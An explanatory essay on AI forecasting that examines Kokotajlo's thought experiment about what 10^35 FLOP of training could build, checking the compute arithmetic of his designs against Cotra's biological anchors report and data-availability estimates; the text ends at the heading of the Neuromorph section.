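# Estimating AI compute requirements by asking what 10^35 FLOP of training could build

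## What 10^35 FLOP means and why the question is asked

Forecasters often predict when artificial intelligence will transform the world economy by estimating how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a capable enough system, then projecting when somebody will be able to afford that many. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) instead fixed the number of operations at 10^35, roughly a trillion times what the largest training runs of 2020 had used, and asked what researchers could build with that many.

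Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher, posted the piece on 1 March 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum where AI forecasts have long been discussed. It was part of a larger investigation commissioned by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London. He was responding to a report that Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy had circulated the year before. Her estimates implied about even odds that 10^35 operations would be enough for world-changing AI, while Kokotajlo put the odds at 90%. The dispute is over how much probability to assign to smaller amounts of computing than Cotra thought most likely, and whether a thought experiment can justify that assignment.

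### Counting operations

A FLOP, short for floating point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or multiplication. FLOP is a count of these steps, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which has a similar abbreviation. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so the "+12 OOMs" in Kokotajlo's title means multiplying by 10^12.

Training compute is the total FLOP that go into producing a trained model. For a language model there is a simple way to estimate it. A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training consists of feeding it data and nudging the parameters so that its output improves. The data for a language model come as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On the way through the network each token costs about two FLOP per parameter, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication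 and one addition. Working out which way to nudge each parameter requires a pass back through the network, which costs about twice as much again. That gives the rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, according to *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, a document on Gwern Branwen's website. The rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Running the trained model takes only two FLOP per parameter per token because it needs no backward pass. The factor of six suits ordinary transformers such as GPT-3, but it can be quite different for other architectures.

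Because the rule multiplies parameters by tokens, a trillion times as much compute as GPT-3 used would train a model a million times its size on a million times as much text. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put the cost of AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, at around a million dollars for about 10^23 FLOP. At that price, 10^35 FLOP would cost 10^18 dollars, or roughly ten thousand years of world economic output. Cheaper chips alone would not solve the problem, because the computation would also need too much energy. In a comment under Kokotajlo's post, Vasco Grilo estimated the energy needed by hardware that runs at the thermodynamic minimum for erasing a bit of information. Assuming a million erasures per operation, he got 2.8 times all the electricity the world generated in 2022.

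The figure of 10^35 FLOP is a useful reference point when compared with other quantities. Nobody is proposing to buy that many operations under 2020 conditions.

### Four terms

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Forecasters account for this with effective compute. Open Philanthropy defined it, in a later report on the speed of AI progress, as a measure combining compute with the quality of the algorithms. If a new training method needs a tenth of the operations an older one did, a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method counts as 10^26 FLOP in the older method's units. Cotra and Kokotajlo both state requirements in 2020 units, meaning the FLOP needed with the algorithms and ideas of 2020. A system that needs 10^35 FLOP by that measure could take far fewer actual operations by the time anyone builds it.

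Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends only on effects, so the AI need not have a humanlike mind or be a single system that can do everything. An engineering tool that can't hold a conversation would qualify if it set off a large enough transition. This matters for judging Kokotajlo's designs, some of which look nothing like a digital person.

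A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, data and training compute. Kokotajlo roughly estimated that the GPT models had followed a steady line across about five orders of magnitude by the time he wrote. Reasoning about 12 more orders of magnitude of compute means extending such a line well past the range anyone has checked.

Horizon length is harder. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, from the AI Futures Project, traces talk of AI "horizons" back to Cotra's report, where the term means the amount of data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to it has helped or hurt. When a model is learning to predict the next word, this is clear almost at once. When a model is learning to handle customer service calls, it might not be clear until the call ends a few minutes later, though Cotra suspected that much of the skill would come from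 faster feedback. A model learning how to learn a profession might get one useful signal only after months or years. The length of a task is only a loose guide to its horizon length. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty, largely because its quick fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

Training compute grows in direct proportion to horizon length, and nobody knew in 2020 which horizon a transformative system would need. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

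### The biological anchors report

Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020's algorithms. She had no such model to measure, so she looked for comparable quantities in biology, where at least one process has produced general intelligence. She blended several guesses into a requirements distribution, which assigns probabilities to possible amounts of training FLOP.

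For four of her six anchors the arithmetic has the same form:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person would in one second. In its visual guide to the report, the research group Epoch AI repeats Cotra's illustration that for a language model this is the time it takes to process three or four words. H is the horizon length in subjective seconds. The remaining factor, K × P^α, is the number of horizons' worth of experience that training requires, and it grows with the parameter count P according to a scaling law. Cotra took α to be about 0.8, so doubling the parameters requires about 1.7 times the data.

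In her three neural network anchors, the model runs at about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, and has some 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. These anchors differ only in H. The genome anchor uses the same running speed but sets the parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million, with horizons of one to 32 years. The lifetime and evolution anchors estimate total FLOP directly, without the formula.

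| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to adulthood | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, horizons of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, horizons of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, horizons of 17 minutes to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
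| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, horizons of about 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

Cotra based the evolution figure on the assumption that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any moment, each computing about as much as a nematode worm, for a combined 10^25 FLOP every second. A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, which gives a total of a few times 10^41 FLOP.

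The weights are Cotra's judgements. She regarded the long-horizon network as a "naive default" that errs on the cautious side, and thought there was about an 80% chance that this much computation or less would be enough. A lower estimate requires believing that some shortcut exists. She gave the medium-horizon anchor the most weight because she expected ordinary techniques, such as splitting long tasks into parts or letting people rate the work early, to cut a horizon of months to hours or days. She left 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low, and could see a case for 25% but not for 50%.

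The compute estimate can depend heavily on how far skills learned over short stretches carry over to long ones. In one of Cotra's simple models, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest-horizon skills, the same share of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on up to about 32 years. If the share is 80%, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the horizon is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. It isn't obvious how anyone in 2020 could have known the share.

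She also cut probability from the bottom of each distribution. She reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least one with massive economic impact. She therefore assigned no probability below that level and reduced it between 10^23 and 10^27, more heavily at the low end. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28. It removed about a tenth of the short-horizon anchor's probability and barely changed the other anchors.

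Blending the anchors gives one wide distribution, which Cotra published as a chart without stating its median. Kokotajlo measured the chart with a ruler and put the median at about 10^35 FLOP. He said he would be surprised if the true share of probability below that mark were under 45% or over 55%. The weights support his estimate. The three anchors with the lowest compute requirements add up to 35%, and so do the two with the highest together with the "none of these" remainder. This leaves the middle of the distribution inside the medium-horizon anchor, whose own median is 3 × 10^34. The lower anchors are closer to that point than the higher ones, so more of their probability lies above it than the higher anchors have below it, which makes the combined median a little higher. Measuring with a ruler is imprecise, but an error of a few percentage points would not matter to an argument about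 50% against 90%.

Cotra described her estimates as "very much in flux" when she announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*. Epoch AI's guide gives the short-horizon anchor a weight of 15% and the long-horizon anchor 20%, while the report reverses these two weights.

Cotra combined the distribution with projections of price, spending and algorithmic progress to get a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), called the report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s and credited it with foreseeing the current boom, but he judged that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer looks plausible. This raises the question of whether somebody could have seen the problem in 2021, and whether it lay in the requirements distribution or in the projections combined with it.

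### The hypothetical

Kokotajlo's story begins in 2016, when a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth and makes every computer 10^12 times faster. Memory, bandwidth and the other ingredients of computing improve to match. Over the next five years, DeepMind still makes a game player, but trains it with 10^35 FLOP instead of the 10^23 used for AlphaStar. OpenAI uses as much for the model it makes in place of GPT-3. Ordinary academic and industrial projects that would have used about 10^20 FLOP use 10^32, and students training networks on their laptops also have a trillion times more compute. One commenter pointed out that the fairy would have to supply other things too, including transistors smaller than electrons, and Kokotajlo replied that he had said it was magic.

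He then asked what AI projects could build in this world and how likely transformative AI was to appear in it by the end of 2020. He answered the first question with five designs, ranging from a brain-sized game player to a rerun of evolution. These mostly prepare the reader for the second question, which he considered the post's main contribution.

The fairy thought experiment is meant to get people to state a probability. With no limit on compute, the answer to "Can we get transformative AI just by using more compute?" is plainly yes, because a large enough neural network can approximate any function and a large enough search will eventually find the right one. People who disagree about AI forecasts disagree about whether a large but not ridiculous amount would be enough, and Kokotajlo proposed 10^35 FLOP as that amount. This is Cotra's median, so anyone who thinks it is much more than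 50% likely to be enough has a measurable disagreement with her. Kokotajlo suggested lowering the figure to 10^29 for groups who all think 10^35 is plainly enough, and raising it to 10^41 for groups who all think 10^35 is hopeless.

Safety was another reason he picked so large a number. In a reply under the post, he said that sketching designs for powerful AI in public already made him slightly uneasy, and that he had been careful to aim at +12 OOMs and not +6.

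Kokotajlo asked readers to ignore the possibility that such fast computers would make people take AI safety more seriously, remove the incentive to develop modern methods for splitting work across many chips, or persuade everybody that they are living in a simulation. These effects would change the odds in the scenario but not how much compute a transformative system needs.

The five years matter because without them, nobody would have time to learn how to use a trillionfold speedup that arrived on New Year's Eve 2020, and "2020's algorithms" would mean only the programs that existed that day. Cotra made a similar allowance, since her definition of what researchers could do with 2020 knowledge gives them two to five years of trying. Kokotajlo gives his researchers five years, the upper end of Cotra's range.

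Even so, the story does not perfectly match the quantity it stands in for. Cotra's distribution concerns the FLOP needed to train one transformative model. In the story, many laboratories have 10^35 FLOP available, and each can first experiment with thousands of smaller runs, themselves far larger than any in the real 2020. This makes success more likely than it would be with a single 10^35 FLOP run. The deadline makes success less likely, because the AI has to exist, and arguably to have begun changing the world, before then. Kokotajlo treated a 50% answer to the question as equivalent, "as far as I can tell", to a 50% mark on Cotra's chart. That seems fair for a rough estimate, but a small difference, such as an answer of 55%, probably does not indicate disagreement with Cotra.

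### Asking what a budget buys

The best short argument for asking what 10^35 FLOP could build, instead of simply arguing about the anchors, came from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a review posted under *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. Asking how much compute an imagined technology would need implicitly assumes that the technology is a reasonable use of that much compute, which may be false. The same resources might allow an easier route to the same end, or a better version of the technology, and these alternatives are much easier to notice once the amount of compute is fixed and the only question is how to use it. Anyone who asks what resources a technology requires, nostalgebraist concluded, should also ask what else those resources could do.

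Under the evolution anchor, replaying the history of nervous systems might take 10^41 FLOP, but a laboratory with that much compute would be foolish to spend most of it simulating worms at the population sizes found in nature. Cotra listed smaller populations and cleaner tests of fitness as fairly straightforward improvements on natural selection, but she did not lower her median, partly to offset other ways in which it might be too low. A forecaster who starts from the anchor can correct for these savings later, or not at all, but anyone who wants to rerun evolution with 10^35 FLOP has to find them first, because the plan does not fit the budget without them.

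Nostalgebraist thought this change of direction was the most valuable part of the post. Kokotajlo agreed that it was useful but said it wasn't his main purpose. He had read Cotra's report several times, filled documents with objections, and found that many of them barely changed the final forecast. The probability at 10^35 FLOP affected it most, so he dropped the rest and wrote about that.

The reversed question still concerns the same quantity. Cotra's distribution covers the minimum compute that would suffice by any method, and she wrote that a training run of the right size would count in an anchor's favour even if it looked nothing like her sketch of it. In principle, then, careful thought about either the anchors or the budget should lead to the same probability. If one approach gives 50% and the other 90%, either the anchors have led somebody to overlook methods that need less compute,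 or the enjoyment of imagining uses for 10^35 FLOP has led somebody to overrate the results. Critics can at least dispute the inputs to Cotra's number one at a time, whereas Kokotajlo's number comes from his reaction to five designs and so depends heavily on how good they are.

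## Designing the systems: a game player and a language model scaled up

Two of Kokotajlo's five designs are far larger versions of systems that existed in 2020. OmegaStar is an enlarged AlphaStar, and Amp(GPT-7) is an enlarged GPT-3 plus programs that call the model many times. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* describes each in a few paragraphs and gives its compute requirements in round numbers. Several of those numbers are wrong, one by a factor of hundreds.

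### OmegaStar

AlphaStar has about 10^8 parameters, and a honeybee has roughly ten times as many synapses. Kokotajlo compared playing AlphaStar to playing a tiny insect that happens to be good at games. Opponents could sometimes trick it into repeating the same stupid mistake, which suggested to him that it followed learned rules of thumb and did little long-term planning.

OmegaStar has ten million times as many parameters, or 10^15, about the size of a human brain if one parameter corresponds to one synapse. It learns all 30,000 games in the library of Steam, an online games shop, and spends as long on each as AlphaStar spent on StarCraft II. The cost of each training step rises in proportion to the size of the network, so the bill is:

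10^23 FLOP (AlphaStar) × 10^7 (size) × 30,000 (games) = 3 × 10^34 FLOP

Kokotajlo put this at 10^34 FLOP, or 10% of the budget, but the correct share is 30%. This error matters less than the assumptions behind the calculation, because the design still fits the budget with 7 × 10^34 FLOP to spare.

One of them is that a brain-sized network needs no more experience of each game than AlphaStar had. Kokotajlo reasoned that larger models seem to need less data to reach a given level of performance, so 10^30 FLOP should be the most that OmegaStar would need to match AlphaStar at StarCraft. That may be right about matching AlphaStar, but getting the full benefit of a larger network takes more data. By Cotra's scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.8, a network 10^7 times larger can use about 400,000 times as much experience. Training on 30,000 games would supply only 30,000 times as much, or about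 a thirteenth of what OmegaStar could use by that estimate. Supplying the rest would take 4 × 10^35 FLOP, four times the whole budget.

This calculation is crude because it assumes that AlphaStar's own training was the right length for its size and that the law holds for game players. The objection is also easy to accommodate. Under the same law, 10^35 FLOP could give a network of about 5 × 10^14 parameters, half the size of OmegaStar, all the experience it needs, at about seven times AlphaStar's playing time per game. Training it would use up the spare compute, but the network would still be about as large as a brain.

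The other assumption is that skills carry over between games. If they didn't, OmegaStar would amount to 30,000 separate players stored in one network, and nobody would expect it to do anything except play those games. Kokotajlo said only that "maybe" it would start to acquire general skills. He would have it rotate through the library, playing each game briefly, to stop it from losing old skills as it learned new ones.

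There was some evidence in 2020 that variety helps. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) cites experiments with CoinRun and Procgen, which generate endless new levels of simple video games. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each level separately and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. This supports Kokotajlo's hope, though the levels of one game share their rules and controls, and a racing game and a puzzle game may share very little. Thirty thousand games could therefore be plenty, or they could be as inadequate as a few hundred levels were in these experiments.

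Some people Kokotajlo consulted also worried that a bigger reinforcement learner might perform worse. Reinforcement learning trains a system on rewards for its actions, and the correction after a reward has to pass back through the whole network. In some architectures the correction shrinks at every step until the earliest layers barely change, a problem called vanishing gradients. Kokotajlo said everyone he talked to still accepted that a larger network would probably do better. Branwen went further and argued that larger networks generally train more stably, citing OpenAI's Dota player, which learned steadily when each update averaged over millions of examples. That is evidence about large batches of data more than large networks, and nobody in 2020 had trained a reinforcement learner anywhere near 10^15 parameters. In the hypothetical, though, researchers could use smaller runs to find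 out what goes wrong.

Kokotajlo had trouble finding uses for the remaining compute. He proposed that OmegaStar also read the entire internet and predict each next word, fill in hidden words and missing pieces of images, and predict later parts of videos. He would also connect it to a chat service, where billions of people could talk to it and it could learn to keep them engaged. One pass through 5 × 10^14 tokens, a recent estimate of all the text that search engines index, would take a transformer with 10^15 parameters about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, or only 0.003% of the budget.

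### Amp(GPT-7)

GPT-7 is an imagined transformer with 10^17 parameters, trained on 10^17 data points from the world's library of video, audio and text. Both figures are several hundred thousand times GPT-3's. If each data point is a token, the usual rule gives:

6 × 10^17 × 10^17 = 6 × 10^34 FLOP

Kokotajlo's post gives 10^34, the same product without the factor of six. With that factor, training takes 60% of the 10^35 FLOP budget and leaves 4 × 10^34 FLOP for everything else.

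He expected GPT-7's loss, which measures how badly it predicts its data, to be about a quarter of GPT-3's. GPT-3's loss was about half that of GPT-1, the first model in the series. He inferred that GPT-7 would be superhuman at every task in the original GPT-3 paper, and at similar tasks with pictures and sound. A loss that low may not be possible, because text is partly unpredictable, which sets a minimum loss for any model.

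The rest of the design is meant to turn a predictor into a system that can carry out tasks. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so a well-chosen prompt can make it perform a particular job. Kokotajlo would let the public build a giant library of such prompts, which he called functions. One might split a vague question into concrete ones, another might draft a plan for reaching a goal, and another might score a passage's accuracy from 0 to 10. Some would search the web, click on links, or make a copy of GPT-7 and train it further on chosen data. Further training on the library would teach GPT-7 to use these functions and write new ones.

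Functions can call other functions. Kokotajlo's example is a fact-checker that divides a text into paragraphs, extracts the factual claims from each, writes a search query for every claim and compares the results with the text. A function for writing articles could then call the fact-checker as one of its steps. He called these arrangements bureaucracies because each call handles one small piece of work and the result comes from how the pieces fit together. The largest would be agents that take in new information, write notes for later use, make plans and carry them out, passing along a text file that states their goal from step to step.

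Nobody knows how to write a good program of that size by hand, so Kokotajlo proposed evolving them. Researchers would generate 50,000 bureaucracies, connect them to the internet and run each for 100 million calls to GPT-7. They would then score the results, copy and vary the best performers, and repeat the process for 50,000 generations. Kokotajlo did not say what the score would measure. This is a large gap, because such a search improves only what somebody can measure.

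### What the search costs

The post's sum for the search is:

50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 calls × 10^17 parameters × 6 = 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP

This is already one and a half times the budget, before any training. A commenter then found two mistakes, one that made the total too high and one that made it too low. The calculation uses six, the rate for training, when it should use two, the rate for running a finished model. Correcting this reduces the total to 5 × 10^34 FLOP. But the calculation also counts each call as a single token, and a call that reads a paragraph and writes a reply uses far more. Even the simplest function can fill the model's context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, and a function built from other functions uses even more. Kokotajlo thanked the commenter for catching the error.

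At 1,000 tokens a call, which is modest for reading a page and answering, the search uses 2.5 × 10^20 tokens and 5 × 10^37 FLOP. That is 500 times the entire budget and 1,250 times what remains after training GPT-7.

However, Kokotajlo described each run in two ways, and the size of the error depends on which he meant. He said a run would be 100 million calls, or about three years of subjective time if each call counts as a second. At about four tokens for each of Cotra's subjective seconds, three years is about 4 × 10^8 tokens, so the whole search would take about 2 × 10^35 FLOP, only five times the remaining budget. If each call used 1,000 tokens, a run would instead amount to around 800 years of reading and writing, and the search would exceed the budget by a factor of about a thousand. A bureaucracy does waste many tokens, because each call has to reread its instructions and notes, so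 three years' worth of tokens would produce less than three years of a person's work.

If the calls stay at 1,000 tokens, the search can fit in several ways:

| Change | Programs | Generations | Calls per program | Parameters | Search cost, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100 million | 10^17 | 5 × 10^37 |
| Shorter runs | 50,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 | 10^17 | 4 × 10^34 |
| Fewer generations | 50,000 | 40 | 100 million | 10^17 | 4 × 10^34 |
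| Smaller model | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100 million | 2 × 10^14 | 10^35 |

Forty generations is very little for a process meant to discover complex organisations. Runs of 80,000 calls seem more tolerable, since each program would still process 80 million tokens, or most of a year of subjective time. The smaller model has about as many parameters as a human brain has synapses. It takes so little compute to train that nearly the whole budget can go on the search, and the rest of Kokotajlo's description stays the same. The design does not obviously need a model 500 times larger than a brain, though someone who thinks the design depends on GPT-7's enormous size will dislike this option.

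Kokotajlo suggested that OmegaStar could replace GPT-7 in the search. At 10^15 parameters and 1,000 tokens per call, the search would then take about 5 × 10^35 FLOP, if running OmegaStar takes as much compute per parameter as a transformer. This is seven times the compute left after training OmegaStar, so this search would also have to be scaled down.

### When text prediction reaches human level

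To show how much 10^35 FLOP could do, Kokotajlo cited Branwen's extrapolation that a brain-sized transformer would need only 10^30 FLOP to predict the next word as well as a person. He also relied on more careful projections by Lukas Finnveden, who had commented on a draft of his post. Branwen and Finnveden both extended trends from GPT-3 in 2020, with very little data on how well people predict the next word.

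Branwen started from a fitted curve for GPT-3's loss on web text:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of about 10^20 FLOP. The formula gives GPT-3 a loss of 1.73. Nobody had measured people on the same text, so he looked for hints in other tests. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0 when given no examples, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between three equally likely words. OpenAI had put humans at between 1 and 2 without giving a source. From hints like this he guessed that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person, which puts human level at a loss of 0.86. He introduced the calculation with the words "If we irresponsibly extrapolate", and solving for C gives 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about 7 × 10^29 FLOP.

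The estimate depends heavily on the guess about how GPT-3's error compares with a person's. Because the exponent is so small, halving the loss takes about two million times as much compute. If GPT-3's error were one and a half times a person's, reaching human level would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If it were three times a person's, the figure would be nearly 3 × 10^33, about six orders of magnitude higher. Nobody could have determined from the available data which guess was right.

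Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, looked at tests of ability instead. OpenAI had published scores for eight models of different sizes on tests of translation, reading comprehension, common sense and other skills. Finnveden plotted the scores against each model's loss. Plotting them against size would have been misleading, because all eight models had trained on the same amount of text, which was more than was efficient for the small ones. He then fitted curves and used a scaling law to estimate how much compute each further drop in loss would take. He thought it more likely than not that scores would be close to the best possible with another five or six orders of magnitude of compute, or roughly 3 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

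Finnveden also objected to Branwen's method, in remarks Kokotajlo quoted in a footnote. He found it odd to assume the slower rate of improvement in general word prediction when LAMBADA scores were improving much faster. If past progress continued, he thought about 10^27 FLOP might be enough to match paid online workers on the tests most like next-word prediction. At the slower rate, LAMBADA would take about 10^30 FLOP.

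This range of 10^27 to 10^30 was a reasonable reading of the trends in 2020, but calling it the point of human-level word prediction was a mistake. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read web passages one token at a time and guess each next token before seeing it, for 18,530 guesses in all. They were right 29% of the time, and GPT-3 was right 56%. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each did no better than the rest. In a second experiment, 54 people estimated which of two tokens was more likely to be the real next token, and they also did worse than small models such as GPT-2-large.

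Some of the gap came from the way models split text into tokens, which is unfamiliar to people. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. Shlegeris and colleagues also traced one circulating figure for human perplexity, 12, to a study in which people had only rated how human some sentences looked. The study had then extrapolated a curve far beyond its data.

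So small models had passed people at word prediction before Kokotajlo wrote, and they clearly could not do most of what people do. A model trained with 10^35 FLOP would predict text far better than people, but this gives his argument little support because models trained with 10^23 FLOP were already better than people at it. Finnveden's projections are better evidence because they concern tests on which people still outscored the models. Even so, he expected a model with top scores on those tests to remain much worse than people at many important tasks.

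### Whether there is enough to learn from

GPT-7 needs 10^17 data points, and the world may not have that many worth learning from. In 2020 Finnveden estimated that the largest public collection of web text held a little over 10^12 tokens. He thought companies could collect at least ten times as much by adding books, more of the web, private email and video. A tenfold increase would still be about 10,000 times too little for GPT-7.

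Later estimates of the stock are much larger. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper they later updated with figures for 2024, counted pages in Google's index, text per page and text per internet user:

| Source | Tokens | Share of 10^17 |
|---|---|---|
| Text that search engines index | 5.1 × 10^14 | 0.5% |
| All web text, including closed platforms | 3.1 × 10^15 | 3% |
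| Images | 3 × 10^14 | 0.3% |
| Video | 1.35 × 10^15 | 1.4% |

The second row includes the first, so the total is about 4.8 × 10^15 tokens, a twentieth of what GPT-7 needs. A model can train on the same data several times, but with diminishing returns, and Villalobos and colleagues allow for at most a fivefold gain. They also expect only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text to be good enough to use. After both adjustments, they estimate that about 4 × 10^14 tokens of public text are available, 1/250 of what GPT-7 needs. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) still uses that figure as the limit.

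A scaling rule published in 2022 widens the gap because it recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-7 has one. A model trained with 6 × 10^34 FLOP under that rule would have 2 × 10^16 parameters and need 4.5 × 10^17 tokens. For a model trained on text alone, the 4 × 10^14 available tokens are enough for a run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, six orders of magnitude below GPT-7's.

The estimate for video is the least certain. One measure of the information in a picture gives about three tokens, while image-reading networks often use hundreds, so Villalobos and colleagues chose 30 and counted each second of video as one picture. They then multiplied by ten years of YouTube uploads and scaled up for other sites, though their inputs multiply to about three times the total they give. If each second instead counts as 30 frames of 300 tokens each, YouTube alone has roughly 9 × 10^16 tokens,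 almost as many as GPT-7 needs, but most would be nearly identical to their neighbours. Kokotajlo's 10^17 data points therefore exist if anything a network can read counts as a data point, but probably not if each has to teach the network something new.

Models can also write their own training data. In the hypothetical, a model with 10^15 parameters could produce 10^17 tokens using 2 × 10^32 FLOP, only 0.2% of the budget. Ensuring the quality of that data is harder. When researchers repeatedly train models on model-written text, the results tend to become more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text helps. Synthetic data has worked best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaZero, for instance, learned from games against itself, and AlphaGeometry from machine-made geometry problems. It is less clear how well this carries over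 to subjects where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones.

Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage in a different way, since the system produces new experience whenever it acts. OmegaStar can play StarCraft for as long as someone pays to run it. But it can run short of variety, because there are only 30,000 games and it learns less from the ten-thousandth hour of a game than from the first. The search over bureaucracies also needs no more human text once it has a model to start from, but it does need tasks whose results someone can score.

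Amp therefore doesn't need 10^17 tokens. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the 4.8 × 10^15 tokens of text, images and video would suit a model of about 2.4 × 10^14 parameters, close to the size at which Kokotajlo's full search fits the budget. Training it would take around 7 × 10^30 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the total, so nearly all of the 10^35 FLOP would go to trial and error. Much of that data is in private posts on closed platforms, however, and a company restricted to good public text could properly train only about 2 × 10^13 parameters, a tenth of the number of synapses in a brain.

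## Designing the systems: simulated evolution, brain simulation and engineering search

OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) would both fall short if the neural networks of 2020 lacked some ingredient of intelligence that extra size could not supply. The other three designs in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* are meant to work even in that case. In Crystal Nights, researchers would look for the missing ingredient by simulating evolution, and in Neuromorph, by testing variations on a scanned human brain. Skunkworks would use the compute to search for better machines instead of building a general mind. All three designs generate candidates, test them, vary the best ones and repeat, so the compute each needs is roughly the number of candidates multiplied by the compute needed to test one.

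### Crystal Nights

The design is named after a short story by Greg Egan about people who breed intelligent life inside a computer. Researchers would build a planet-sized virtual world, stock it with many kinds of primitive creatures and let them compete. Each creature would have a virtual genome, a library of code that builds its body and mind, and sexual reproduction would shuffle pieces of that code. The simulation would run for a billion years of simulated time if necessary.

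Kokotajlo took the compute estimate from Cotra's evolution anchor, to which she gave a weight of only 10%. The estimate of about 3 × 10^41 FLOP covers 10^21 worm-sized nervous systems, each running at 10^4 FLOP per second for a billion years. Cotra chose worms after comparing them with humans. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP per second each perform nearly as much computation as all those worms, but the human population has been that large for only an instant of evolutionary time, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same.

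Kokotajlo rounded the total to 10^41 and concluded that his researchers would have to be a million times more efficient than evolution. Without the rounding, the factor is three million. The total covers only nervous systems. Simulating bodies, weather and terrain would take more compute, and he wanted physics and graphics much better than any existing video game's.

The uncertainty here is enormous. Kokotajlo cited an earlier estimate by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that runs from 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP. At the low end the rerun has to be a thousand times cheaper than the original, and at the high end 10^16 times cheaper, which no list of tricks is likely to achieve. He proposed these shortcuts:

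- Start with sexually reproducing land animals that already have large brains.
- Give the creatures traits that nature never offered. They could come back to life several times, pass parts of their trained brains to their offspring, and grow big brains without needing more food or a wider birth canal.
- Overrule competition that helps individuals at the expense of their species, such as the race for larger antlers. Raise the mutation rate, and step in when a species gets stuck.
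- Reward intelligence directly. Monoliths scattered across the world could dispense food to any creature that solved a puzzle, and some might teach English.

He expected a team of experts to think of more. He estimated the savings only for the head start, which he thought would plausibly save at least one or two orders of magnitude. Saving two would leave a factor of 30,000 to find. He used dog breeding to illustrate how direct rewards could speed up evolution, since it has changed wolves much faster than natural selection changes wild animals. But breeders mostly work with variation that a species already has, and their progress slows when it runs out. A new mental ability might need new mutations. Raising the mutation rate would supply them sooner, up to the point where harmful ones accumulate faster than selection can remove them.

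Simulating a smaller population, which Cotra considered and Kokotajlo's list mostly leaves out, may save more compute than any of these shortcuts. The total is so large because it includes 10^21 worms at every moment, nearly all from lineages that never led to anything intelligent. Simulating 3 × 10^14 worms for a billion years would take just under 10^35 FLOP, with no other shortcut. But nobody could know in advance which lineages to leave out, and a smaller population might evolve more slowly because rare useful mutations would appear less often.

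10^35 FLOP also looks like enough to simulate the final stretch of human evolution. At 10^15 FLOP per second for a human-sized brain, it would simulate a million such brains for about three million years. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a similar period, and for most of it there were probably fewer than a million of those ancestors. But this simulation has to begin with something like an ape, and nobody in 2020 knew how to program one. Kokotajlo's head start has the same weakness, since large-brained land animals are a good part of what evolution took so long to produce. He said in a footnote that the project would actually begin with small brains and spend only a fraction of its compute on them.

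A three-million-fold saving in compute seems possible on paper, but it rests on guesses that no experiment had tested. Earth's history may also be a poor guide to how much compute it takes to evolve intelligence. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so evolution on Earth may have been very lucky, and a rerun might need many attempts.

A commenter who works in aerospace questioned whether researchers could build virtual worlds good enough to produce useful intelligence. Kokotajlo answered that the world doesn't have to be accurate, only complex in the right ways. In Egan's story, the creators change the physics so that it takes less compute to simulate and is friendlier to intelligent life. The commenter accepted this, adding that people evolved under one set of physical laws but can still do well in video games with different ones.

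### Neuromorph

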